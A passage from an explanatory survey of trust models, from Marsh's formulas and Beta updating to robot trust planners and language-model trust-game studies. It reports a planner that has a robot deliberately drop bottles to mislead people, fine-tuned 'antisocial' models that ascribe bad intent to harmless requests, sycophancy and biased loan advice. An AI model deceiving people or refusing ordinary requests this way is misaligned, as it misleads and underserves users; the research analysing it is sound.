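where *U* is the utility of the situation to the trustor, *I* is its importance, and *T* is an estimate of general trust based on memories of the trustee in similar situations. An optimist takes the highest value it remembers, a pessimist takes the lowest, and a realist takes the average. The agent cooperates if situational trust exceeds

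cooperation threshold = *I* × *R* / (*C* + *T*)

where *R* is the perceived risk and *C* is the trustee's perceived competence.

In the backup case, suppose the assistant's average trust in the user is 0.6, her competence is 0.7, and freeing the space has a utility of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5. Situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24. If the folder holds temporary files and the risk is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.04, so the assistant deletes them. If the folder holds the original recordings and the risk is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.35, so the assistant refuses. For jobs that have to be done anyway, Marsh suggested safety nets, such as working in stages or monitoring the other agent. The assistant could move the recordings to temporary storage until someone has checked the drive.

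Marsh wanted important situations to require more trust, but his formulas multiply both sides of the comparison by importance, so it cancels out. When the assistant already knows a user's competence, any importance above zero leads to the same decision.

Negative numbers cause a worse problem. Suppose the user has lied so often that *T* is −0.6, and her competence is 0.2. Situational trust is −0.24, but the threshold for the recordings is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.2 − 0.6), or about −1.13. Since −0.24 is above the threshold, the assistant deletes the recordings even though it distrusts her, and a greater risk would lower the threshold further. Marsh recognised that the formula gave nonsensical results like this and considered returning to an earlier version that divided by competence alone.

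He also left open how much trust should change after each interaction, and simply added or subtracted a percentage in his own simulations.

### Trust as a Beta distribution

Probability theory gives a more principled way to update. Suppose each of the user's claims has the same unknown chance *p* of being true. A Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a curve over the possible values of *p* that is higher at more plausible values. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it suits a user the assistant has no evidence about.

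After *s* true claims and *f* false ones, Bayes' rule multiplies the flat curve by *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*, the probability of that record for each value of *p*. The result is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), so each success adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second. The mean of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Eight successes and two failures give Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75. One more failure lowers the mean to 9/13, or 0.69.

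The two numbers also reflect how much evidence there is. A user with 80 true claims and 26 false ones has the same mean of 0.75, but another false claim would lower it only to 0.74. A stranger and a user with ten true and ten false claims both have a mean of 0.5. Marsh's single number could not tell them apart, but the user's curve is much narrower than the stranger's.

The weak point is the assumption that *p* is constant. A dishonest user could build a good record by making many true claims about temporary files, then lie about the recordings. Separate counts for each kind of task would help, but the assistant would have less evidence about each kind.

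### Forgetting and betrayal

People also change, so old evidence may mislead. A forgetting factor accounts for this by shrinking the counts of past successes and failures before each new outcome is added. The table applies a factor of 0.9 to these counts but not to the starting values of 1 and 1.

| Order of the ten outcomes | Mean without forgetting | Mean with forgetting | With forgetting, after one more failure |
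|---|---|---|---|
| Eight successes, then two failures | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Two failures, then eight successes | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The order of outcomes matters only with forgetting. Forgetting makes the assistant react faster to change, but it also limits the evidence the assistant can accumulate to the equivalent of ten outcomes, so even a user with a very long good record quickly loses the assistant's trust after bad outcomes.

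Human trust may fall more easily than it rises. Marsh drew on research on personal relationships suggesting that failing to return a favour reduces trust substantially, while returning it increases trust slightly, if at all. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses Bayesian inference to model how people's trust in a robot strengthens and decays over time.

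A Beta distribution reproduces some of this pattern without treating betrayal specially. If the mean is 0.75 after ten outcomes, a failure lowers it by 0.058 and a success raises it by only 0.019. But after two successes and eight failures, the mean is 0.25, and a success changes it more than a failure does. A researcher who finds that trust falls faster than it grows should check whether this also happens when trust is low. If it does, the model needs to give failures extra weight, for instance by counting each one as three.

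*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early robot failures led to dramatically lower trust than later ones. A Beta estimate also immediately drops more after an early failure. A failure on the first occasion lowers it from 0.50 to 0.33, while a failure after eight successes lowers it from 0.90 to 0.82. However, a forgetting factor makes early failures matter less by the end of the session, so adding one would make the model less like people if a bad first impression stays with them throughout.

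### Robots that estimate a person's trust

The same mathematics can describe trust in the opposite direction, from a person to a robot. The robot cannot observe this trust directly, so it has to infer it from what the person does. Xu and Dudek's *OPTIMo*, an early model of this kind, estimates a person's trust while the person and robot work together.

Chen and colleagues went further and used the estimate to plan the robot's actions with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when something relevant, here the person's trust, is hidden. The robot keeps a probability for each possible level of trust, updates these probabilities after each of the person's choices, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole task. This requires one model of how trust changes with the robot's performance and another of how trust affects what the person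 does. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses the same two kinds of model for a robot whose human supervisor can take over from it.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a robot cleared away three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it reached for an object, a person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The last row of the table follows from the rewards.

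| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward if the robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Reward if the person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success that justifies leaving it to the robot | Any above 0% | Above 67% | Above 75% |

Someone who puts the robot's chance of success at 70 per cent should let it take the can but not the glass, because the stakes are higher for the glass even though the level of trust is the same.

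The researchers built the two models using data from 222 people who watched videos of the task and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. They assumed that trust is a single number and that its next value depends on its current value and on whether the robot succeeded, failed or was interrupted. They estimated the size of each effect from the data, so trust could fall at a different speed than it rose.

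A simplified example shows how the robot learns about the person. Suppose it considers high and low trust equally likely, and people step in to save the glass 20 per cent of the time if their trust is high and 80 per cent if it is low. If the person leaves the glass to the robot, the probability of high trust rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The robot learns much less when the person leaves it a bottle, because even people with low trust have little reason to step in. But moving a bottle successfully can still increase trust at almost no risk.

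The planner therefore started with the bottles and attempted the glass only once it estimated that the person's trust was high enough. Chen and colleagues compared it with a strategy that maximized immediate reward and so started with the glass. Across tests with 201 people online and 20 working with a real robot, people stepped in significantly less often with the trust-aware strategy.

The robot always succeeded in those comparisons. When the researchers made it likely to fail with the glass, the planner sometimes had it drop bottles on purpose, so that an overly trusting person would step in before it broke the glass. The drops make people's trust in its handling of the glass more accurate by misleading them about how it handles bottles, which works only because people generalise from one to the other. Chen and colleagues also assumed that people would not expect the robot to deceive them,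 which may stop being true once people notice the deception. *ToP-ToM* (2023), which describes another robot that takes human trust into account, warns that a robot's deception can cause trust to collapse.

These robots represent someone else's trust without trusting that person. Saying that a machine represents someone else's trust is the most modest of the three claims a researcher could make about it.

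### Agents that learn to trust in the trust game

In the models described so far, programmers gave the machine a variable for trust. The agents in *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had no such variable. They used reinforcement learning, which means they tried actions and came to prefer those that brought more reward. Two agents played the trust game repeatedly and took turns as trustor.

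The researchers simplified the choices so that the trustor, who started with 1 unit, sent all or nothing, and the trustee returned half of the tripled amount or nothing. A trustor who sent the money finished with 1.5 if the trustee returned half and 0 otherwise, compared with 1 for keeping it. The trustee received 1.5 for returning half, 3 for returning nothing, and 0 if the trustor sent nothing.

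Each agent had a table of values for its possible actions, depending on what both players had chosen in the previous round. It usually took the action with the higher value, but chose at random 1 per cent of the time once learning had settled down. After each round it updated the value of its action:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best value next round)

The learning rate *α* determines how much the latest round changes an action's estimated value, and the discount factor *γ* how much future rewards count. Suppose a trustor values sending money at 5, gets nothing back, and expects its best action next round to also be worth 5. If *γ* is 0.9, the value of sending money falls to 4.95 with a learning rate of 0.1 and to 4.55 with a rate of 0.9.

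Trust became common only when the learning rate was low and the discount factor high, so that agents retained what they learned over many rounds and gave weight to future ones. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, trust declined for about 100 rounds because betrayal earned more. Trustors then stopped sending money to partners who had just betrayed them, which removed the advantage of betrayal, and trustees began to return money. This made trusting profitable, and trusting and returning money reinforced each other. Without being programmed to do so, trustors eventually sent money only if the partner had chosen to return it in the previous round.

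Trust appeared only if the trustee returned at least what the trustor had sent, a third of the tripled sum, and largely disappeared if trustees had to return more than about 80 per cent. Zheng and colleagues interpret this upper limit as a desire for fairness, but their agents responded only to their own rewards, so the limit shows only what was profitable for them. More random actions also reduced trust, because agents punished each other for accidents.

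Zheng and colleagues conclude that experience and concern for the future are enough to produce trust, without outside influences such as reputation. That conclusion is too strong as an explanation of the original trust game, which Berg and colleagues had strangers play once. The simulated agents met the same partner repeatedly and could see what it had done. They also had information that human players lack. A human trustee who receives nothing has no choice to make, but the simulation recorded whether the trustee would have returned money even when the trustor sent none. A trustee could therefore show that it had begun to reciprocate before the trustor risked anything.

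In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) also trained agents by reinforcement learning under various settings of the game, and analyzed mathematically how trust emerges. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes later work that combined reinforcement learning with reputation and social norms.

### Robots that learn whom to believe

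The trustor in the backup case has to judge a claim, which is more like deciding whose advice to follow than like making an investment. In an experiment by Vanderbilt and colleagues, 90 children aged three to five watched an adult give another adult good or bad advice about which of two boxes contained a sticker. The same adviser then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds distinguished helpers from tricksters.

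*Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) adapted this task for Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper first followed each person's advice blindly six times and recorded whether it found the sticker. For each person, it then used these records to build a separate Bayesian network, a set of probabilities linking what the person believed and suggested to what the robot believed and did.

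The researchers gave the robot either a mature or an immature theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. After a misleading suggestion, the mature version recorded that the person knew where the sticker was, while the immature version recorded that the person believed the suggestion. When a helper later pointed to a location, both versions estimated a 65 per cent probability that the sticker was there and looked there. When a trickster pointed, the mature version estimated 35 per cent and looked in the other place, while the immature version again estimated 65 per cent and looked where the trickster had pointed.

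This matches the difference between older and younger children, but the robot did not develop from one stage to the other. The researchers chose its stage, and it learned only the probabilities. The mature robot's success also shows that distrust can be as useful as trust if the liar is predictable, since a trickster who is always wrong reveals the sticker's location as surely as a helper does. A user who is always wrong about backups would be just as informative, but most unreliable people are wrong only some of the time.

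Vinanzi and colleagues also gave the robot a memory for judging strangers. When it meets someone new, it samples past episodes with other people and builds a network from them. Older episodes fade, while surprising ones get up to three copies, which makes them more likely to influence the result. In simulations, a robot that had mostly met helpers tended to trust the next stranger, and one that had mostly met tricksters tended to distrust them. This general tendency resembles Marsh's basic trust, except that the robot derives it from experience with particular people.

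The rule was meant to make betrayals hard to forget, but it gives extra weight to any surprise. If a person makes ten suggestions, one lie among nine honest suggestions gets as much extra weight as one honest suggestion among nine lies. The rule therefore does not reproduce a general tendency for trust to fall faster than it grows.

### How these systems do on the five tests

Suppose the assistant in the backup case keeps a Beta estimate for each user and each kind of task, and deletes a folder only if the estimate is high enough given the possible loss. The table compares this hand-coded system with the two that learn.

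| Test | Hand-coded Beta estimate | Agents of Zheng and colleagues | Robot of Vinanzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Past outcomes only | Previous round only | Past outcomes only |
| Target | Passes for users and tasks | Passes for partners, with only one task | Passes for people, with only one task |
| Distinctness | Passes in part | Fails | Passes in part |
| Control | Passes | Passes in part | Passes in part |
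| Updating | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The hand-coded estimate does well because its programmer built in most of what the tests measure. It passes the target test because it has separate counts, and the control test because changing them changes what the assistant deletes, especially when the possible loss is large. Charm and cheerfulness can't affect it because they aren't among its inputs. But it also ignores a file listing or a remark that the drive is full, so it fails the evidence test in the form that matters most in conversation. It also can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, because each counts as one failure.

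Agents that learn do not pass more of the tests. The values in Zheng and colleagues' agents fail the distinctness test because they combine the partner's reliability with the size of the payoff. If the experimenter multiplied the money by five instead of three, trusting would become more valuable even with an equally reliable partner. The result of the control test is mixed. Changing the values would change what the agents do, but the amount of trust did not depend on what fraction of its money the trustor sent. This is weaker evidence against the agents than it may seem, since sending more increases the possible gain and loss in the same proportion, and an agent that simply maximises its average winnings would also ignore the fraction. The agents did respond when the return no longer covered the investment.

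Vinanzi and colleagues' robot comes closest to fully passing the distinctness test, because its network represents the person's beliefs separately. In principle, this lets it distinguish deception from error, as Castelfranchi and Falcone would want. But the people in the experiment were instructed either always to help or always to mislead, so nobody made an honest mistake. The sticker task also did not vary the stakes, so it could not show whether trust affects behaviour more when the possible loss is larger.

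*And so, to Calculations*, a textbook chapter on a model like Marsh's, leaves aside whether such systems really think in terms of trust, on the grounds that they sometimes behave as if they do. But the learning agents, unlike a hand-coded estimate, provide evidence that a rule for withdrawing trust after betrayal can arise from rewards alone. That makes it more plausible that a system trained for other purposes could acquire a similar rule, though in Zheng and colleagues' simulations this required a repeated partner, a visible record and a narrow range of learning settings.

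## How language models behave when they must trust someone

In the backup case, the AI assistant has to decide how much to rely on a user's word. Researchers have studied how language models make such decisions by having them play the trust game, asking them what to do about a person in a short description, and giving them questionnaires about trust. The results often conflict, and each method can produce answers that look like trust but have another cause.

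### First transfers in the trust game

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models play versions of the trust game as 53 invented people, each with details such as a name, a gender and an address. GPT-4 sent a median of 70 per cent of its money across these personas. The researchers concluded that the models showed trust behaviour, and that GPT-4 resembled human players particularly closely.

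In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested models without assigning them a persona. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot, since renamed Gemini) play a version of the trust game in which both players start with 12 points and the trustor can send 0, 4, 8 or 12. They compared the models' choices with those of 82 women who had played the same game in an earlier experiment.

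In a single round, the models and the women all sent about half of their points. As trustees, the models returned 23 to 32 per cent of the points they held, while the women returned 17 per cent. These holdings include the trustee's own 12 points, so if the trustor sends 8 points, which are tripled to 24, the trustee holds 36. At these rates, a model would return about 8 to 12 points and the trustor would at least break even, while a woman would return about 6, a loss of 2. Returning more points is a sign of trustworthiness rather than trust, because the trustee is not relying on anyone.

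The models were much less like people when they played six rounds with the same partner. When a trustee returned 10 percentage points more, human trustors sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard changed what they sent by less than 1 point, and Claude sent about 2 points less. However, each model made the moves for both players and played several games per request, so it had no separate partner to learn about. This weakens the evidence that the models fail the updating test, in which trust should rise or fall with experience.

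No single percentage describes how much ChatGPT-4 trusts people, because the amount it sent also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a single round, it sent 23 per cent when Ou and colleagues told it to be selfish and 73 per cent when they told it to be unselfish. Across the experiments, changing the persona made 2 to 2.5 times as much difference as changing the model.

### Learning whether a partner repays

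In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) gave models a separate partner to learn about, a program that returned nothing, half or all of the tripled money in each of ten rounds. Before each round, the researchers told the model how many rounds remained, that its partner had not changed, and how much the partner had returned on average. They also told it to maximise profit, be helpful or seek risks.

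The table shows what some of the models earned, as a share of the most they could have earned if they had known the program's rule in advance. That maximum is $100 if the program returns nothing, because the best choice is to keep $10 in every round. It is $150 if the program returns half, and $300 if it returns everything.

| Instruction and model | Program returns nothing | Program returns half | Program returns everything |
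|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit: o1-mini | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Maximise profit: o3-mini | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| Maximise profit: DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| Be helpful: o3-mini | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Be helpful: DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Seek risks: o3-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Seek risks: DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 99% | 98% |

A trustor that never sends anything always finishes with $100, which is 100, 67 and 33 per cent of the three maximums. OpenAI's o1-mini got these scores when told to maximise profit, so it apparently never sent enough to find out whether its partner, a program, would repay it. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that it could test its partner with a small amount and send more if some came back. This cost it about $7 when the partner returned nothing, but earned it far more when the partner was generous.

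In the reasoning that Li and colleagues quote, o1-mini called the game "one-shot", although the prompt gave the number of rounds remaining. It then gave the standard argument for sending nothing to a selfish trustee, which it may have learned from the many economics texts that contain it. If so, its refusal shows that it recognised a famous game, and is weak evidence of how it would treat a user who claims to have made a backup.

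Li and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's better results to forward planning and early signs of theory of mind. However, o3-mini did about as well as DeepSeek-R1 when told to be helpful. It learned from its partner's record, sending little to the program that returned nothing and nearly everything to the one that returned it all. When told to seek risks, it failed this updating test, sending all its money in every round to a partner that never returned any.

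### Forecasting what other people will return

A trustor's expectation is easier to interpret than the amount it sends, because generosity and appetite for risk also affect the amount. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured the expectations of 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast. They wanted to estimate each model's prior, which is what it expects before it has evidence about a particular trustee.

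Yan and colleagues showed a model the results of five games and asked what share of the money the next trustee would return. If it answered 40 per cent, they showed it five new games in which each dollar had a 40 per cent chance of coming back, and asked again. Because each step passes on only a little evidence, the answers gradually depend less on the starting figures and more on the model's own expectations. They repeated this for 30 steps, starting from values between 10 and 90 per cent, and the answers usually settled within 20 steps.

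The method assumes that the model updates roughly by Bayes' rule, starting from a Beta distribution. Even then, the average is more reliable than the spread, because the answers will have the right average but vary too little if the model outputs its best estimate at each step instead of a random draw from its updated distribution.

In published experiments, human trustees return 37 per cent on average, slightly more than the third that a trustor needs to break even. GPT-4.1's predictions of this share were closest to the human figures. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do. The answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two values, as if there were two types of trustee.

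A match with human results is hard to interpret, because the prompt asked the model to imagine being a behavioural economist. GPT-4.1 may simply have been better at recalling what such experiments find. Its forecasts did have some connection with how it repaid trust. When GPT-4.1 played the trustee, a model of its choices based on its elicited expectations had a typical error of 0.119, slightly lower than the 0.127 for one based on the human figures.

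Yan and colleagues also varied the description of the trustor. GPT-4.1 predicted that a cold, incompetent trustor would get back 18 per cent. The prediction rose to 20 per cent for a trustor who was only competent, about 35 per cent for one who was only warm, and 45 per cent for one who was both. GPT-4.1 was predicting that others would repay a warm trustor more generously, which does not show that it trusts warm people itself.

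### Whether models act as they predict

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' predictions about people's trust match how the models act when role-playing those people. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 how traits such as age and openness affect trust, then had each model play the trustor as 50 different personas. A model was consistent if, for example, it predicted that older people would send more and its older personas did send more.

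The researchers scored how well each model's predictions matched its later transfers, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. When they explained the game and asked about trust, the typical score was 0.40 or 0.50, depending on the model. The wording affected individual results. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's prediction about age scored −1 when the question did not mention the game and 0.80 when it did. Across all the traits, however, explaining the game did not make predictions more accurate.

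When asked for dollar amounts, all three models made a different error. They overestimated openness's share of the variation in transfers by about 55 percentage points. Reminding the models of their own predictions before they played raised the score from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1 for the smaller Llama, but lowered Gemma's from 0.40 to 0. Models also tended to predict their own transfers less accurately the more rounds ahead they predicted.

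These were predictions about how certain kinds of people behave, so a mismatch doesn't show that a model expressed trust in its partner and then sent no money.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) came closer to testing this in *Social Priors*, because they asked what a model expected from a partner and also recorded what it sent. They fine-tuned (further trained) copies of Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 invented documents each. Some copies were trained on documents in which people mostly use AI chatbots to help others, and other copies on documents in which people mostly use them to exploit others. The researchers call these the prosocial and antisocial models, after the users in the documents.

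Both kinds of model then received a record of ten past games in which an AI-assistant user had returned plenty of money. The two kinds predicted almost the same return, about $15, if they sent their full $10, so different predictions can't explain why the prosocial models sent $8.60 and the antisocial models sent $3.70.

Generosity could explain part of it, because the prosocial models still gave more to AI-assistant users on average in a control game where the other player could return nothing. Results for the antisocial models varied considerably between training runs. The models also gave their expectations in response to a separate request, so they may not have made the same forecast when deciding how much to send.

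### The same record from a person and a random device

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a person or a random device decides how much money comes back. The past results on display were the same in both cases. The table shows how much of their $10 the models sent after ten past games.

| Who decides, and the record | Prosocial models | Antisocial models |
|---|---|---|
| A person who returned plenty | $8.60 | $7.30 |
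| A person who returned little | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device that returned plenty | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A random device that returned little | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial models sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record but sent most of their money when a device had the same record. General caution about losing money would have reduced both amounts. The models also were not simply unwilling to benefit people, because the other participant still received any money that the device did not return.

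The antisocial models reacted differently to the same losses depending on whether a person had chosen those losses. This difference is relevant to the distinctness test, which separates trust from a mere probability estimate. Li and colleagues cite evidence that fear of betrayal makes people less willing to trust, which would produce a similar pattern.

A simpler explanation is that a random device's past results may be poor evidence of its next one, so a model could reasonably ignore a bad run. A person's past choices are better evidence of what that person will do. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to tell the model the exact chance of a good return in both versions.

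The effect was weaker in another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, whose antisocial version sent $3.50 to a device with a bad record and $1.50 to a person. All of these models had extra training meant to change their view of people, so the results are better evidence of what such training can do than of how an ordinary assistant behaves.

### Deciding about a person in a description

Lerman and Dover used situations less well known than the trust game. In their five scenarios, a user asks about a manager, a friend who wants a business loan, a friend founding a nonprofit, a trip guide or a babysitter. The description gives the person high or low competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as an age, gender and religion, which makes 144 versions of each scenario. The researchers ran each version 12 times on GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, for a total of 43,200 simulations. About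 1,000 people answered the same questions, each about one description.

In the manager scenario, changing the description from low to high competence raised the models' ratings of the manager's competence by an average of 3.58 points, compared with 1.57 for people. The gaps for benevolence and integrity were similar. These figures measure how strongly the models reacted to the descriptions, but not how much they trusted the manager.

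The researchers measured trust in the manager with a short questionnaire. In the other scenarios, they asked for an amount, such as dollars to lend or hours of babysitting. The table shows how closely these answers correlated with ratings of competence and integrity.

| Scenario | Competence, GPT-5 | Competence, people | Integrity, GPT-5 | Integrity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
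| Loan | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Donation | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Trip guide | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

GPT-5 was more consistent than people mainly when the answer was a sum of money or a number of hours. People differ in what they consider a large loan, which weakens the correlation even if everyone would lend more to a competent friend. The GPT-5 simulations are like asking one person the same question 1,728 times. This difference in design explains part of the models' greater consistency, and Lerman and Dover acknowledge that it complicates the comparison.

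The models also distinguished more sharply between competence, benevolence and integrity than people did, in line with the theory of Mayer and colleagues. But the theory and its questionnaires are probably in the models' training data, so a model could reproduce the textbook pattern without forming its judgements that way. The four scenarios other than the manager one make this less likely, although the questions about the three qualities still came from a published trust questionnaire.

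Characteristics that are not evidence of trustworthiness influenced the models more than they influenced people, especially when money was involved. Most models recommended lending men about $5,000 more than women. They also recommended lending Jewish applicants $2,000 to $14,000 more, depending on the model, and one recommended giving a 60-year-old nonprofit founder up to $1,700 more. The models showed little such bias in the manager, babysitter and trip guide scenarios, so a model that looks fair in one setting may not be fair in another.

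The wording of the scenarios raises a further doubt. In the loan scenario, the user first asks about the friend's chances of success, then asks how much to lend. A model could recommend a small loan because it expects the business to fail, even if it considers the friend honest. The user would also be the one to lose the money, so the model acts as an adviser and takes no risk, even within the scenario.

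Models can also describe trust between other people. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2 in a pilot study using five conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student, Alex. GPT-4o described trust as growing after Alex improved his proposal, and as strained after he missed a deadline for the second time without asking for help. It also described the professor as now doubting Alex's competence but still offering him support.

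These responses do not show whether GPT-4o would trust Alex. The prompt already listed willingness, competence and safety as the things trust depends on, so GPT-4o did not have to come up with these categories. Its answer also incorrectly stated that the professor had asked for a clear methodological approach. One question did not specify whose trust it meant, and some models discussed one person's trust while others discussed both people's.

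### Asking a model whether it trusts

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, compared a questionnaire with two kinds of behaviour. They paired GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each with a copy of itself. One copy was the trustor, and the experiment gave it a reason to trust the other in one of 24 ways. These included small talk with jokes or compliments, prewritten conversations, and instructions stating that the two were old collaborators. The researchers then measured trust in three ways:

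- The trustor answered 18 questions from a scale for people in close relationships, which covers dependability, faith and predictability.
- It decided how much to invest in 36 versions of investment games, with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000.
- It heard an argument against an answer it would normally give, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere or which of two politicians did more good, and then answered the question. The argument was the same however the experiment had built trust.

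Small talk made GPT-4o and Gemini report much more trust in their partner, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. Building trust increased how much the models invested, mainly for Gemini. It also made all three models easier to persuade, although the partner's arguments were no better than before.

To see whether the measures agreed, Buyl and colleagues calculated correlations across the 24 ways of building trust, after averaging the three models.

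| Questionnaire scale | $10 games | $1,000 games | $100,000 games | Persuasion, disputed questions | Persuasion, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Faith | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Predictability | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 |

These figures would be clearly positive if stated trust were a good guide to behaviour. With only 24 points, a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is about 0.4 or stronger in either direction. Only two of the 15 are that strong, both in the $1,000 games. The evidence that the questionnaire fails to predict behaviour is therefore better than the evidence that it predicts the opposite.

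On average, all 24 methods made the models easier to persuade on disputed questions, and none reduced their stated faith. So the correlations also don't mean that models became harder to persuade as their stated trust rose. The methods differed in which measure they affected more. A prewritten chat between gaming friends raised faith by 15.7 points and persuasion by 11.5. Telling the trustor about a mentoring relationship raised faith by only 0.9 points but persuasion by 20.

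Averaging the models could also produce a negative correlation even if no single model's statements contradicted its behavior. Small talk raised stated faith mainly in GPT-4o and Gemini, while efforts to build trust reduced investment mainly in DeepSeek, when the stakes were higher. Separate correlations for each model would show whether this happened.

The two implicit measures, investment and persuasion, also disagreed with each other, with correlations ranging from −0.26 to −0.04. A researcher who used investment games to predict how easily a model can be persuaded would therefore have got it wrong too, so models' poor descriptions of their own trust are only part of the problem.

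### Sycophancy and imaginary stakes

Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire partly measures sycophancy, language models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In their experiment, the trustee asks the trustor the questions, including whether the trustor has found it dependable, and after a friendly chat the agreeable answer is yes. Kumar and colleagues' results fit this suspicion, since their antisocial models reported the least trust in people on a questionnaire and also gave the least sycophantic replies to requests for advice.

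Sycophancy could also explain the persuasion results, since changing an answer to please a friendly partner looks the same as trusting that partner's knowledge. The question about politicians is especially ambiguous because it has no answer that the partner could know. A better test would make all the conversations equally friendly and vary how often the partner had been right before. The experiment used 24 methods, all meant to build trust, so it can't show whether a long, hostile conversation would have made the models just as easy to persuade.

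Imaginary stakes are a problem for every method, so it matters whether the amount at stake affects a model's choices. In Buyl and colleagues' experiment it generally did, and before any attempt to build trust, the models tended to invest a smaller share of larger budgets. Ou and colleagues cite work by Johnson and Obradovich showing that models respond to actual incentives in the trust game. Both results suggest that a model can take a possible loss into account.

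Requests that involve no payoff are closer to an assistant's normal work. When Kumar and colleagues gave their models ordinary, harmless requests, the antisocial models attributed bad intentions to the user in 78 per cent of cases, compared with at most 2 per cent for the others. The antisocial models also revised their judgements less when shown the user's earlier requests. Such an assistant might refuse to delete the folder in the backup case even for an editor whose previous backups had all been sound.

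## How language models decide which sources to believe

In the backup case, the assistant has to decide how much to believe the user's claim. Researchers can study this kind of decision directly by giving a model a claim, changing what it knows about the source, and seeing whether its belief in the claim changes.

### Epistemic vigilance

People depend heavily on what others tell them, but others can be mistaken or lie. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. Some assess the source and others the content.

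Assessing the source means judging whether a speaker is competent and benevolent. Benevolence here means the speaker intends to share true information with this audience, so it includes honesty, which Mayer and colleagues would count as integrity. Assessing the content means checking whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. If you believe Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is only 22, you must either doubt Lucy or stop believing he is a doctor, because becoming a doctor takes many years.

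In the backup case, the assistant could judge the user by her last ten claims about backups. It could also notice that the recordings take up three terabytes and the drive she mentions holds only two, which would make her claim false no matter how honest she had been before.

Vigilance is compatible with trust, and Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to collide with us but still watch where they are going.

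Experiments on which sources a model believes test trust more closely than the trust game does in one respect, because generosity or a taste for risk would not lead a model to believe one stranger's report over another's. But the model usually has nothing at stake when it only states a belief, so these experiments measure perceived trustworthiness. They do not show whether the model would rely on the source when a mistake would have serious consequences.

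### How much a report should count

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an even chance that a backup exists, which is a prior probability of 0.5. A source then reports that it does, and this source is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backup is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The calculation is simpler in odds. The source is four times as likely to report a backup when there is one as when there isn't (0.8 against 0.2), so its report multiplies the odds by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1. If a second source with the same record has checked the drive independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16:1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. But if the second source only forwarded the original message, it adds no evidence and the probability is still 0.8.

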